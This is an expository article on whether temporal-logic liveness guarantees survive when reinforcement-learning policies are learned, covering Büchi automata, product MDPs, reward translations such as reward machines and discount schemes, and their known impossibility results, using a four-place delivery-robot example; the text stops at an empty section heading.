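# Whether temporal-logic liveness guarantees hold when a reinforcement-learning policy is a neural network

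## Liveness, and what an exhaustive check proves

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, using numerical rewards. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on behaviour that never ends, and engineers have used it since the late 1970s to state what software and hardware must do. For about a decade, researchers have combined the two by writing a task as a formula, training a program to fulfil it and, where the environment is small enough, proving that the trained program does. Such a proof can cover requirements that testing cannot settle, such as that a robot will keep returning to its charger for as long as it runs. But the proof comes from checking a complete list of states, and many learned programs today are neural networks working in environments whose states nobody can list. How much of the guarantee still holds for these programs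 depends on what the proof relied on.

### A robot with four places

Suppose a delivery robot works on one floor of a building and is always in one of four places: an office, a hall, a charging dock, or a stairwell that it can fall into but not get out of. People block the main corridor to the dock half the time. A narrow passage is usually free but runs along the edge of the stairs.

| Place | Action | Place one step later |
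|---|---|---|
| Office | wait | office |
| Office | leave | hall |
| Hall | go to the office | office |
| Hall | take the main corridor | dock (0.5), still in the hall (0.5) |
| Hall | take the narrow passage | dock (0.81), still in the hall (0.1), stairwell (0.09) |
| Dock | stay | dock |
| Dock | leave | hall |
| Stairwell | any | stairwell |

This table defines a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, the actions available in each, and a probability for every next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. It may use the whole history or choose at random, but the simplest kind assigns one action to each state. Once such a policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which moves between states by chance alone.

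Many reinforcement learning methods find a policy by estimating values. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the robot can expect from that state on. Because that sum runs over an endless future, most methods multiply a reward that comes *k* steps later by γ^k, where the *discount factor* γ is a number a little below one. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The verification literature also uses "value" in another sense. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a policy with respect to a requirement as the probability that a run meets it, so a late arrival counts as much as an early one. The two definitions can rank policies differently. If the robot receives a reward of one unit on first reaching the dock, the narrow passage has the higher discounted value from the hall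 for any γ below about 0.87, despite the stairs.

With four states, a learner can use tabular learning, which keeps a separate number for each state and action in a table, so correcting one entry doesn't change the others. When there are too many states for a table, the learner uses *function approximation*, in which a single function with shared parameters, typically a neural network, computes the numbers for all states. A correction based on an event in the hall then also changes the estimates for the office.

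### A requirement that no log can refute

The robot's orders are to return to the dock again and again and never to enter the stairwell. In LTL they read:

GF dock ∧ G ¬stairwell

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps, each labeled with the basic facts that hold at that step. F φ ("finally") is true if φ holds now or at some later step, and G φ ("globally") is true if φ holds now and at every later step. X φ is true if φ holds at the next step, and φ U ψ is true if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step until then. These operators can be nested. GF dock means that at every step there is a visit to the dock now or still to come, so the robot visits the dock infinitely often. FG dock is stronger, because it requires that from some step on the robot is always at the dock.

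The two halves of the orders differ in kind. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treated a property as a set of infinite sequences of states and drew the line as follows. A property P is a *safety* property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. G ¬stairwell is one, since the step at which the robot falls settles the matter. P is a *liveness* property if every finite sequence, whatever it contains, has some continuation that lands in P:

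for every finite α there is an infinite β such that αβ ∈ P.

GF dock fits this definition. Suppose a log records a million steps in the office and no visits to the dock. Adding an endless run of "dock" states produces a sequence with infinitely many visits, so the log does not contradict GF dock. The same is true of any finite log, however long. A finite log cannot confirm the formula either, because a robot that has docked ten thousand times may never dock again. The continuation β may be any sequence of states, even one that the building makes impossible, so the classification depends on the formula and not on the robot.

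GF dock sets no deadline, and adding one would make it a safety property. "Dock at least once in every 200 steps" is a safety property because 200 steps without a visit violate it permanently, and a tester can look for such a stretch. Safety and liveness also need different kinds of proof. As Alpern and Schneider note, a safety proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. A liveness proof rests on well-foundedness, which means that some quantity keeps falling until the good event happens and cannot fall forever.

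### From formula to automaton

Nobody can examine infinite sequences one by one, but a machine with finitely many states, called a Büchi automaton, can read them. Some of its states are accepting, and it moves from state to state as it reads the facts of each step. It accepts an infinite sequence if some run over that sequence passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Three states are enough for the robot's orders: *away*, where the automaton starts, *docked*, which is accepting, and *fallen*. If the robot enters the stairwell, the automaton moves to *fallen* and never leaves that state. Otherwise, it moves to *docked* when the robot is at the dock and to *away* when it is not.

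Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, showed how to split such an automaton into a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part is built by deleting every state from which no accepting state is reachable, here *fallen*, and making all the remaining states accepting. It accepts exactly the sequences that avoid the stairwell. The liveness part is built by deleting the same states but redirecting each move that led to them to a new accepting state with no exit. It accepts every sequence that docks infinitely often or ever touches the stairwell. A sequence that both automata accept satisfies the original orders. The same construction works for any property that has a deterministic Büchi automaton.

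"Deterministic" means that each reading leads to exactly one next state. The robot's automaton is deterministic, but some formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton, and FG dock is the standard example. A Büchi automaton for FG dock has to switch, at some visit to the dock, to a branch that requires the robot to stay there forever, but the readings so far don't show which visit is the right one. A nondeterministic automaton accepts if at least one run succeeds, so the choice can in effect depend on the future.

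That device fails when chance decides what comes next. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example, an automaton over the letters *a* and *b* that accepts every sequence but has to commit, before each letter, to which one is coming. If fair coin tosses determine the letters, the sequence belongs to the automaton's language with probability one, but the probability that the automaton commits correctly forever is zero.

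Limit-deterministic Büchi automata restrict where nondeterministic choices can occur. *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* (Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, 2016) defines them as having a first part that may contain choices but no accepting transitions, and a deterministic second part that contains all the accepting transitions. A run crosses from the first part to the second and never returns. In the paper's translation from LTL, the crossing is the only free choice, and it commits the run to which "always" clauses hold from then on. Staying in the first part a little longer never prevents a run that could still succeed from succeeding. A policy can therefore delay the crossing until the robot's long-run situation has settled, and the paper proves that the automaton then yields the correct maximum probability on every MDP. Some other limit-deterministic automata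 lack this property because they force the commitment before the long-run situation is known.

The older choice for MDPs was the deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition also specifies events that must eventually stop. It can be far larger than a Büchi automaton. For a conjunction of three fairness conditions, Sickert and colleagues obtained a Büchi automaton with 9 states, while one Rabin translator produced 198 states and another ran out of time or memory. In the worst case, both kinds of automaton grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. According to Hahn and colleagues, Büchi acceptance is also easier to turn into a reward for learning.

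### The robot and the automaton side by side

The *product MDP* runs the environment and the automaton together. Each state pairs the robot's place with the automaton's state. An action moves the robot with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton then updates its state according to the robot's new place. Four places and three automaton states make twelve pairs, but the robot can reach only four: (office, *away*), (hall, *away*), (dock, *docked*) and (stairwell, *fallen*). Here the product does little more than mark the dock as accepting.

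For other formulas, the automaton supplies memory. A robot that parks at the dock forever satisfies GF dock but never delivers a parcel. Adding GF office rules this out, but then a policy that always takes the same action in the hall fails, because the main corridor never leads to the office and the route to the office never leads to the dock. The automaton for the longer formula records which place is due next, so the hall becomes two product states, and one fixed action in each is enough. As Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, an optimal memoryless policy on the product always gives an optimal finite-memory policy on the original MDP. If the automaton is limit-deterministic, each crossing becomes an extra action in the product that changes the automaton's state without moving the robot.

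### Checking a fixed policy

If the policy assigns an action to every product state, the remaining transitions form a Markov chain. The check first finds the chain's *bottom components*, which are sets of states that the process can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. With probability one, a process on a finite chain eventually enters a bottom component and then visits every state in it infinitely often, a standard fact on which *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) relies repeatedly. A bottom component is therefore *accepting* if it contains an accepting state and *rejecting* if it doesn't. The check then computes the probability of reaching an accepting component by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state.

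Here are four policies for a robot that starts in the office.

| Office | Hall | Dock | Bottom components reached | Probability of meeting the orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave | main corridor | leave | {hall, dock}, accepting | 1 |
| leave | narrow passage | stay | {dock}, accepting; {stairwell}, rejecting | 0.9 |
| leave | narrow passage | leave | {stairwell}, rejecting | 0 |
| wait | main corridor | leave | {office}, rejecting | 0 |

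The figure 0.9 is the probability *x* of reaching the dock from the hall by the narrow passage. The robot reaches the dock with probability 0.81 and ends up back in the hall with probability 0.1, so *x* = 0.81 + 0.1*x*, which gives *x* = 0.9. A robot that takes this passage once and then parks succeeds nine times in ten. If it leaves the dock again after each visit, it faces the same risk on every round. It completes ten trips without failing with probability 0.35, and the probability that it never fails is zero.

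The policy in the last row waits in the office. No log of its behaviour could prove that it violates GF dock, because a log records only what the policy has done so far. The check covers everything the policy can do from now on, so it finds the violation immediately.

"Probability one" is slightly weaker than "always". Under the policy in the first row, the main corridor could be blocked at every attempt, and that run would violate GF dock. Its probability is the limit of 0.5^n, which is zero. Probabilistic verification disregards such runs. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, for example, count a program as correct if almost all its runs satisfy the formula.

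### When the policy is still open

If nobody has chosen a policy yet, the matching search is for *end components*. An end component is a set of states, together with some of their actions, within which the robot can choose to remain for ever while still being able to reach every state in the set. Sickert and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which is to build the product, compute its largest end components, determine which are accepting, and find the maximum probability of reaching one of those. The robot has two largest end components. One is the stairwell, and the other contains the office, the hall and the dock with all their actions except the narrow passage, which might carry the robot out of the set. The second is accepting because it includes the dock. A robot that starts in the office is already inside it, so the maximum probability is one.

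*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) restates the result that, within any end component, the best achievable probability of meeting the requirement is either zero or one. An accepting end component shows only that the robot *can* keep visiting the dock. The policy that waits in the office also stays inside the accepting end component for ever, but the states it keeps visiting form a rejecting bottom component. Finding an accepting end component therefore proves that a good policy exists, but any particular policy still needs its own check.

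For the yes-or-no question whether some policy succeeds with probability one, there is a more direct test. According to van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, the answer is yes exactly when some policy keeps an accepting state reachable from every state that it can itself reach. The classical algorithm finds the states where this is possible by elimination:

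1. Start with all the states and drop those from which no accepting state is reachable. For the robot, this removes the stairwell.
2. Rule out every action that might lead to a state already dropped. This removes the narrow passage.
3. Repeat with what is left until nothing more drops out. The office, the hall and the dock survive, since the main corridor still connects them to the dock.

### Possible transitions count, exact probabilities do not

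That algorithm uses no probabilities, because whether an omega-regular requirement (a class that includes every LTL formula) can be met with probability one in a finite MDP depends only on which transitions are possible. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore treat finding the states where this is possible as a pure graph problem. To see why the probabilities don't matter, suppose that under a fixed policy the process can reach an accepting state from every state it can enter. With *n* states, some path to an accepting state takes at most *n* steps, and because there are finitely many states, the chance of reaching one within *n* steps is always at least some fixed *p* > 0. The chance of reaching none in *k* successive stretches of *n* steps is then at most (1 − *p*)^k, which tends to zero as *k* grows. This holds from any moment on, so the process visits accepting states infinitely often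 with probability one, although a smaller *p* can mean longer waits between visits.

A verdict of "probability one" remains correct whatever the errors in the estimated probabilities, as long as the list of possible transitions is right, but a single missing transition can make it wrong. In the example, if the main corridor is free only one time in a hundred, the robot needs 100 attempts on average, but the policy in the first row of the table still succeeds with probability one. If the robot falls in the narrow passage only once in a billion attempts, the policy that uses the passage on every round still has probability zero of success. That probability changes to one only if the fall is impossible. Intermediate figures such as the 0.9 above do depend on the exact numbers.

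The argument needs a finite state space, because with infinitely many states there may be no smallest *p*. For example, a robot in an endless corridor with a dock at one end might move towards the dock with probability *q* at each step and away from it otherwise. The possible transitions are the same for every *q* strictly between zero and one, but the robot returns to the dock infinitely often with probability one only if *q* is at least one half. If *q* is lower, it eventually leaves and never comes back. *When are Stochastic Transition Systems Tameable?* (2017) shows that the analysis by bottom components still works for some infinite systems that have a finite attractor, which is a finite set of states that the process is certain to reach.

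### What the check needs

An exhaustive check takes three inputs: a list of every state, the set of possible transitions, and the policy's action in each state. (If the answer is to be a probability other than zero or one, it also takes the exact transition probabilities.)

The number of states is usually what limits an exhaustive check. For a fixed chain, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis give a test whose running time is linear in the size of the chain and exponential in the length of the formula. Formulas tend to be short, but chains are often large. Sickert and Křetínský, in *MoChiBA*, name the size of the product as the limiting factor in this kind of analysis. If the robot's building has thirty doors that may each be open or shut, the four places become more than four billion states. A robot that steers by camera images or continuous positions has no usable list of states.

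The transitions are a separate problem, because reinforcement learning normally starts with unknown transition probabilities, and the learner sees only the transitions that occur. A fall that happens once in a billion attempts will probably be missing from its data, and a check of the resulting model would then find no risk of falling in the narrow passage.

The policy's actions are easy to obtain by comparison. A table lists them, and a network can be run on each state in turn, so for a small environment the check works on a trained network as well as on a table. But the result holds only for that exact assignment of actions. If further training changes only the robot's action in the office, from "leave" to "wait", the probability of meeting the orders falls from one to zero.

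## Turning a formula into rewards

An exhaustive check requires a policy that already exists. Finding one by reinforcement learning means first translating the formula into rewards, because the learner only maximizes reward. The translation is correct if every policy that earns the most reward also has the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. One obvious scheme, giving the robot one unit of reward for each visit to the dock, can fail this test, and so can several more careful schemes.

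### Rewards that depend on history

An ordinary reward function depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. It cannot reward the robot for docking only if it has been to the office since its last visit to the dock, because the state at the dock is the same whether or not it has. A *reward machine* adds this memory. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a tuple (U, u₀, δ_u, δ_r). U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the initial state. The rule δ_u gives the next machine state from the present one and the environment's new state, and δ_r gives each machine state its own reward function.

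An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one state. For deliveries, two states are enough. In *office due*, the robot earns no reward, and arriving at the office switches the machine to *dock due*. In *dock due*, arriving at the dock earns one unit and switches the machine back, so a robot that parks at the dock earns nothing more.

The learner treats each pair of environment state and machine state as a single state, as in a product MDP. Given the current pair, the reward doesn't depend on earlier history, and each policy earns the same reward as before, so standard algorithms apply.

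A Büchi automaton delivers one verdict on an infinite sequence, but a reward machine produces a stream of numbers r₀, r₁, r₂, … that still has to be combined into one. There are two usual ways to do this:

discounted sum: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

limit average: the long-run value of (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{t−1}) / t

Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the discounted sum, although it favours early arrivals and F dock does not.

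### Why no discounted machine can stand for "eventually"

Suppose the main corridor is closed and the robot has two ways to reach the dock, where it will park permanently. It can take the narrow passage, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or wait for a lift that comes with probability 0.001 at each step. Waiting for the lift satisfies F dock with probability one. But with one unit of reward on arrival and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted return is about 0.90 for the passage and 0.09 for the lift, so a policy that maximizes return takes the passage. A discount factor closer to one would correct this particular choice, and a better-designed reward machine might too.

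Alur and colleagues prove that no such repair works in general. They assume that the designer, like the learner, doesn't know the transition probabilities but does know the states, actions, starting state and labels. For some environments, whatever discounted reward machine the designer picks for "eventually", there are transition probabilities under which a policy can collect the most reward without having the highest probability of reaching the goal.

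1. Take a building where the passage always works and the lift never comes. Only the passage leads to the dock, so the machine has to pay more for it, by some margin ε.
2. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. After some number of steps *t*, discounting makes everything still to come worth less than ε/2.
3. Now change the building slightly. The lift does come in the end, but so rarely that the robot will almost certainly still be waiting after *t* steps, and the passage fails with a tiny probability.

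The rewards hardly change, so the passage still yields more. But it now reaches the dock with probability just below one, while the lift reaches it with probability one. The argument doesn't depend on the machine having finitely many states, so it also rules out rewards that depend on the entire history. With small changes, it covers safety requirements too. Because the robot never leaves the dock once it arrives, F dock and GF dock are true of the same runs here, so the counterexample also applies to the requirement to be at the dock again and again.

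The proof fixes the rewards and the discount factor before choosing the environment. In the schemes that work for LTL, the environment comes first, and each environment has some parameter setting that is correct for it.

### Paying for acceptance

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, took their rewards from a deterministic Rabin automaton. Such an automaton has a list of pairs (Gᵢ, Bᵢ) of sets of states, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often. The reward for pair *i* on the product MDP is

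w_G > 0 in the states of Gᵢ, w_B < 0 in the states of Bᵢ, and 0 elsewhere.

The learner runs once for each pair, and a graph search on the resulting Markov chains then shows which learned policies, if any, satisfy the formula with probability one. The paper's theorem covers only formulas that some policy can satisfy with probability one. It guarantees that, for some pair, there are a discount factor γ* below one and a penalty w_B* such that maximising the reward for that pair finds a satisfying policy whenever γ is at least γ* and the penalty is at least as severe as w_B*.

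Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) refuted this with two small examples in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, an agent starts in one corner of a square of four cells. It must eventually stay forever in either of the two neighbouring cells and never enter the cell diagonally opposite. At each step it can rest or go, and if it goes, chance decides which of the two cells next to it it enters. Going once and then resting satisfies the formula with probability one. But the Rabin automaton has a separate pair for each good cell, and each learning run rewards only one pair. If the agent lands in the other good cell, it gets more reward by leaving again and risking the forbidden cell. With even odds for the two directions, the best policy for either pair succeeds with probability 2/3. Nobody can choose the right pair in advance, because it depends on where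 chance takes the agent.

*Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) bases its rewards on a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has no Rabin pairs to choose from. The automaton can have several accepting sets, and an accepting run must visit each of them infinitely often. The method keeps a list of the sets still to be visited. Entering a state in a listed set earns a fixed reward r_p > 0 and removes that set from the list, while every other step earns 0. When the list is empty, the method refills it. The paper concludes that a policy that maximizes expected discounted reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula, arguing that satisfying it is the only source of reward.

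That reasoning leaves out how often the reward comes. As Hahn and colleagues point out, a policy that is certain to produce an accepting transition every ten steps is better than one that has a 0.5 probability of producing them at every step and otherwise produces none. At γ = 0.99 and one unit per accepting transition, the first policy earns about 10 on average and the second earns 50. Moving γ closer to one doesn't reverse the order, because the second still averages five times as much reward per step.

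Their second example makes this a counterexample, using a formula of the same form as the robot's orders, GF g ∧ G ¬b. One action is certain to satisfy the formula. Another is a gamble that, if it succeeds, leads to a place where the reward comes more often. When the gamble's chance of success exceeds one half, it earns the higher average reward, and also the higher discounted reward if γ is large. The automaton is a plain Büchi automaton, so the constant reward causes the failure, not the Rabin condition. Alur and colleagues note that the scheme of Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening has the same fault for any discount factor below one.

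*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) keeps the same rewards for finite environments and extends the method to continuous ones, where a neural network estimates the values. When a network is used, the method also adds a small random amount to the reward in every state so that the network's weights do not all change in the same way. The paper gives a proof only for finite state spaces and relies on experiments for the networks.

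### A small chance of stopping

Hahn and colleagues make the frequency of rewards irrelevant by turning the Büchi condition into the goal of reaching a single state. They add a new state *t* to the product and choose ζ between zero and one. Whenever the process takes an accepting transition, it jumps to *t* with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The only reward is one unit for reaching *t*, with no discounting, so a policy's value is the probability that it eventually reaches *t*.

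If a policy keeps the process in an accepting bottom component, the process takes accepting transitions for ever, and one of them will lead to *t* with probability one. In a rejecting bottom component there are no accepting transitions, so the probability is zero. How soon or how often the accepting transitions come makes no difference. Errors can only come from accepting transitions that occur before the process has settled into a bottom component, since these may lead to *t* on a run that would later have failed. If *a* is the true probability of satisfying the formula, *p* the probability of reaching *t*, and *f* the expected number of accepting transitions before the process settles, then

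a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

For example, suppose one policy takes a single gamble and then docks for ever with probability 0.5, while another docks exactly ten times and then falls down the stairs for certain. The second policy reaches *t* with probability 1 − ζ¹⁰. At ζ = 0.9 this is 0.65, so the second policy has the higher value. At ζ = 0.99 it is below 0.10, so the first policy correctly ranks higher, since only it can dock for ever.

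Let δ be the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. If (1 − ζ)f is smaller than δ for every policy, then any policy that maximises the chance of reaching *t* also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. If some policy can satisfy the formula with probability one, any ζ works, because a policy reaches *t* with probability one only if it cannot end up in a rejecting component.

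In practice, ζ matters even then. Hahn and colleagues tested a model with two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions all the way along but ends in a rejecting component, while the second has none until it reaches an accepting component. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each setting of ζ. When ζ was small, the process nearly always jumped to *t* somewhere along the first chain, so the estimated values of the two chains were too close to tell apart. The program then chose between the chains at random and satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. When ζ was large enough for the estimates to separate, the probability rose abruptly to one.

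The scheme also produces ties. In the office, the action "leave" has value one under the best policy, but so does "wait", because the robot can wait once and still leave later. Waiting forever has value zero, but the robot can't tell this from the values of the two actions. The theorem is about policies that reach *t* with the highest probability, and a policy that picks a highest-valued action in every state is not always one of them. Hahn and colleagues' program, Mungojerrie, deals with this by choosing at random among the actions tied for the highest value.

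### Two discount factors

Without discounting, the equations that Q-learning tries to solve can have several solutions, and the algorithm may settle on a wrong one. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore kept all discount factors below one, but used two of them:

| State | Reward | Discount on everything later |
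|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| any other | 0 | γ |

Both factors tend to one, but γ has to get there much faster, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to zero.

A single path shows what this achieves. Suppose the robot is at the dock, spends *n* steps elsewhere, comes back, and repeats this for ever. Let G be its return, that is, the total discounted reward from a visit to the dock onwards. The visit itself pays 1 − γ_B and multiplies everything later by γ_B. The *n* steps elsewhere pay nothing, and each multiplies what follows by γ. The robot is then back where it started, so

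G = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γⁿ G, which gives G = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γⁿ).

When both factors are close to one, this is roughly 1 / (1 + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)). The fraction in the denominator tends to zero, so G tends to one, however large *n* is. If the robot instead visits the dock only *b* times and never comes back, its return is at most

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + … + γ_B^(b−1)) = 1 − γ_B^b,

which tends to zero for any fixed *b*. With a single discount factor for all states, the first return would tend to 1/(n + 1), the share of steps that the robot spends at the dock, and the fault of the constant reward would be back.

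The settings determine how close the returns come to one and zero. Bozkurt and colleagues used the first pair of factors below in their experiments.

| Path, starting at the dock | Return with γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 | Return with γ_B = 0.9999, γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps away between visits, for ever | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 steps away between visits, for ever | 0.096 | 0.990 |
| 20 steps at the dock, then never again | 0.182 | 0.002 |

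With the first pair, the path that leaves the dock for good after 20 steps has almost twice the return of the path that visits it every 10,001 steps forever. With the second pair, the path that keeps visiting the dock has the higher return, as it should.

The value of a policy is the average return over its paths. When γ is close to one, paths that satisfy the Büchi condition have returns close to one and the rest have returns close to zero, so as γ tends to one, the value of every policy tends to its probability of satisfying the formula. A finite product has only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so there is a smallest positive difference d_min between their satisfaction probabilities. Once every policy's value is within d_min/2 of its satisfaction probability, a policy with a lower satisfaction probability cannot have a higher value. Bozkurt and colleagues conclude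 that for every γ above some threshold γ′, the policy with the highest reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

They tried the method on a task much like the delivery robot's. A robot in a nursery has to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, stay out of a danger zone, and fetch an adult if the baby wakes up. The formula was translated into an automaton with 47 states, and the resulting product had 940 states, small enough for a table of values. Q-learning found a policy that carries out the rounds.

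The two-factor scheme and the extra state *t* are closely related, because multiplying all later rewards by γ_B has the same effect on expected reward as ending the run with probability 1 − γ_B. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) used this in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*. In their earlier scheme with ζ = 0.99, a learner goes through 100 accepting transitions on average before its first reward. The later version gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, whether or not the run ends there. If a policy reaches *t* with probability *p*, its expected total reward is p/(1 − ζ), so the ranking of policies stays the same and the learner receives rewards much sooner. This is equivalent to discounting by ζ at accepting transitions and nowhere else. It leaves only one parameter to set, and long gaps between accepting transitions no longer reduce the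 return. But it also removes the discounting between accepting transitions that Bozkurt and colleagues had introduced to make the solution unique.

The choice of automaton also affects learning. With a limit-deterministic automaton, a learner that makes a bad move into the accepting part cannot undo it until the next episode. In their work on good-for-MDPs automata, Hahn and colleagues built Büchi automata with at most two successors for each symbol read. Their experiments indicate that learning benefits from automata that leave less room for wrong choices and let the learner correct earlier ones.

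### Average rewards

An alternative to discounting, which can distort the formula, is to average the reward over the whole run. This works for "eventually". A machine can give a reward of zero until the robot first reaches the dock and one at every step from then on, so the average is one if the robot ever arrives and zero if it doesn't. Alur and colleagues present this machine and a similar one for safety.

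For "dock again and again" (GF dock), Alur and colleagues prove that no single machine that reads only labels, such as "dock" or "not dock", is right for every environment. Such a machine has to give a higher average reward for docking at every step than for never docking, by some margin. But a robot that docks once every million steps for ever also docks infinitely often, and its average reward can be almost the same as if it never docked. An action that leads to constant docking with probability slightly below one then has a higher expected average reward than an action that is certain to lead to rare docking for ever, although the second is more likely to satisfy GF dock. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for one environment's states and actions could do better.

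Le and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives*, showed that it can. Knowing the states and actions helps because the machine can then reward the robot for following a plan instead of for docking. For example, it could give one unit of reward whenever the robot leaves the office, tries the main corridor or leaves the dock, and nothing for any other action. A robot that keeps to this plan has an average reward of one, whether the corridor is free half the time or once in a million attempts, and it docks infinitely often with probability one. A robot that waits in the office or falls down the stairs has an average reward of zero.

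This plan is right only if the corridor is sometimes free. If it is always blocked, the machine rewards the robot forever for trying it. The designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, so Le and colleagues' machine also records which transitions have occurred and adjusts its rewards to them. This can make the machine very large, because each set of observed transitions may need its own state.

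Average rewards are harder to learn from than discounted ones, so Le and colleagues approximately solve a sequence of discounted problems whose discount factors tend to one. The user doesn't have to know a correct discount factor in advance, because the sequence eventually passes it. This method guarantees that the policies become optimal in the limit, but it gives the user no rule for when to stop.

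*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) covers a narrower class of problems and lets the agent learn in one continuous run, without resets. The formula has to be an *absolute liveness* property, which means that a sequence satisfying it still does so after any finite beginning is added. GF dock has this property, but G ¬stairwell does not, because the added beginning could contain a fall. The environment has to be *communicating*, which means that the agent can reach any state from any other. The delivery robot's problem meets neither condition, because its orders include a safety requirement and its building has a stairwell it cannot get out of. A robot that only had to satisfy GF dock, on a floor without stairs, would meet both. In the paper's experiments, the average-reward method did better than methods based on discounting.

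### Thresholds that depend on the environment

The correctness theorems for ζ and for the two discount factors have the same form. For every finite environment and formula, there is a threshold below one such that, if the parameter exceeds it, every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the formula. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) gives a similar guarantee for another Büchi-based reward when the discount factor is close enough to one. These guarantees do not contradict the impossibility result for discounted reward machines, because the threshold may differ between environments.

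Computing the threshold requires δ and *f*, or d_min and the expected times between visits. All of these depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Alur and colleagues call this the main drawback of the ζ scheme and note that users pick a large default value instead. They also list as an open problem whether any translation could do without such a parameter while changing the environment only in ways a learner can simulate.

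A default discount factor can be wrong by a wide margin. Suppose the robot may no longer park at the dock, and that the narrow passage is free nine times in ten but the robot falls there once in a billion attempts. Using the passage on every round meets the orders with probability zero, while always using the main corridor meets them with probability one. But the corridor takes two attempts on average and the passage only about 1.1, so with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 the return from the dock is 0.9989 for the passage and 0.9980 for the corridor. A learner that solves this reward problem perfectly will choose the passage. The corridor has the higher return only if γ is within about a billionth of one, and the designer can't know that without knowing how often the robot falls.

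The ζ scheme ranks these two policies correctly for every ζ, because one of them satisfies the formula with probability one. But at ζ = 0.99, the corridor has value one and the passage's value is only about one ten-millionth lower. A policy can therefore be almost optimal for the reward and still be certain to violate the formula. The theorems don't exclude this, because they don't apply to policies that are only close to optimal.

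Alur and colleagues show that this gap extends beyond one scheme. They call a translation *robust* if, for any tolerance ε on the probability of satisfying the formula, there is a tolerance ε′ on the reward such that every policy within ε′ of the best reward is within ε of the best probability. They prove that there is no robust translation from LTL to discounted rewards, even if the designer may change the environment, as long as each step of the changed environment uses at most one step of the real one.

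A slight change in transition probabilities changes discounted values only slightly, but it can completely change the best policy for a formula. Suppose a robot can choose between an action that is perfectly safe and one that leads straight to disaster. If the first action instead carries a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster at every step, and the second a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent safety, the second becomes the better choice. Repeating the first forever is certain to end in disaster eventually, while the second succeeds with probability one in a billion. Yet the actions' discounted values barely change. The same sensitivity limits the guarantees any algorithm can give after a fixed number of samples, even one that stores every value in a table.

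## What tabular learning guarantees

The theorems about rewards describe the policy that a perfect learner would reach. A real learner stops after finitely many samples, and its guarantees are weaker than people often suppose, even if it stores a separate number for every state and action. "Guarantee" can mean three things here. A learner is *optimal in the limit* if its policies would converge to the best one with unlimited training. It is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if the user can calculate, before training starts, a number of samples after which the policy is very likely to be close to the best. The third kind of guarantee comes from an exhaustive check, which proves that one finished policy satisfies the formula but proves nothing about the learner.

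### Optimal in the limit

Q-learning keeps one entry Q(s, a) for each state *s* and action *a*. If the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and lands in *s′*, the entry moves a fraction α of the way towards *r* plus the discounted value of the best entry in *s′*:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that in a finite environment with γ below one, these entries converge to the true optimal values with probability one. The proof requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. It also requires the step size α to shrink slowly enough for the entries to reach those values, but fast enough for random fluctuations to average out.

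The resulting policy is optimal for the reward. It is therefore optimal for the formula only if the discount factors exceed their unknown thresholds or tend to one, as in the method of Le and colleagues. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) calls the existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical because they need too many samples and it is unclear how to choose their key parameters.

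### Two buildings that look the same

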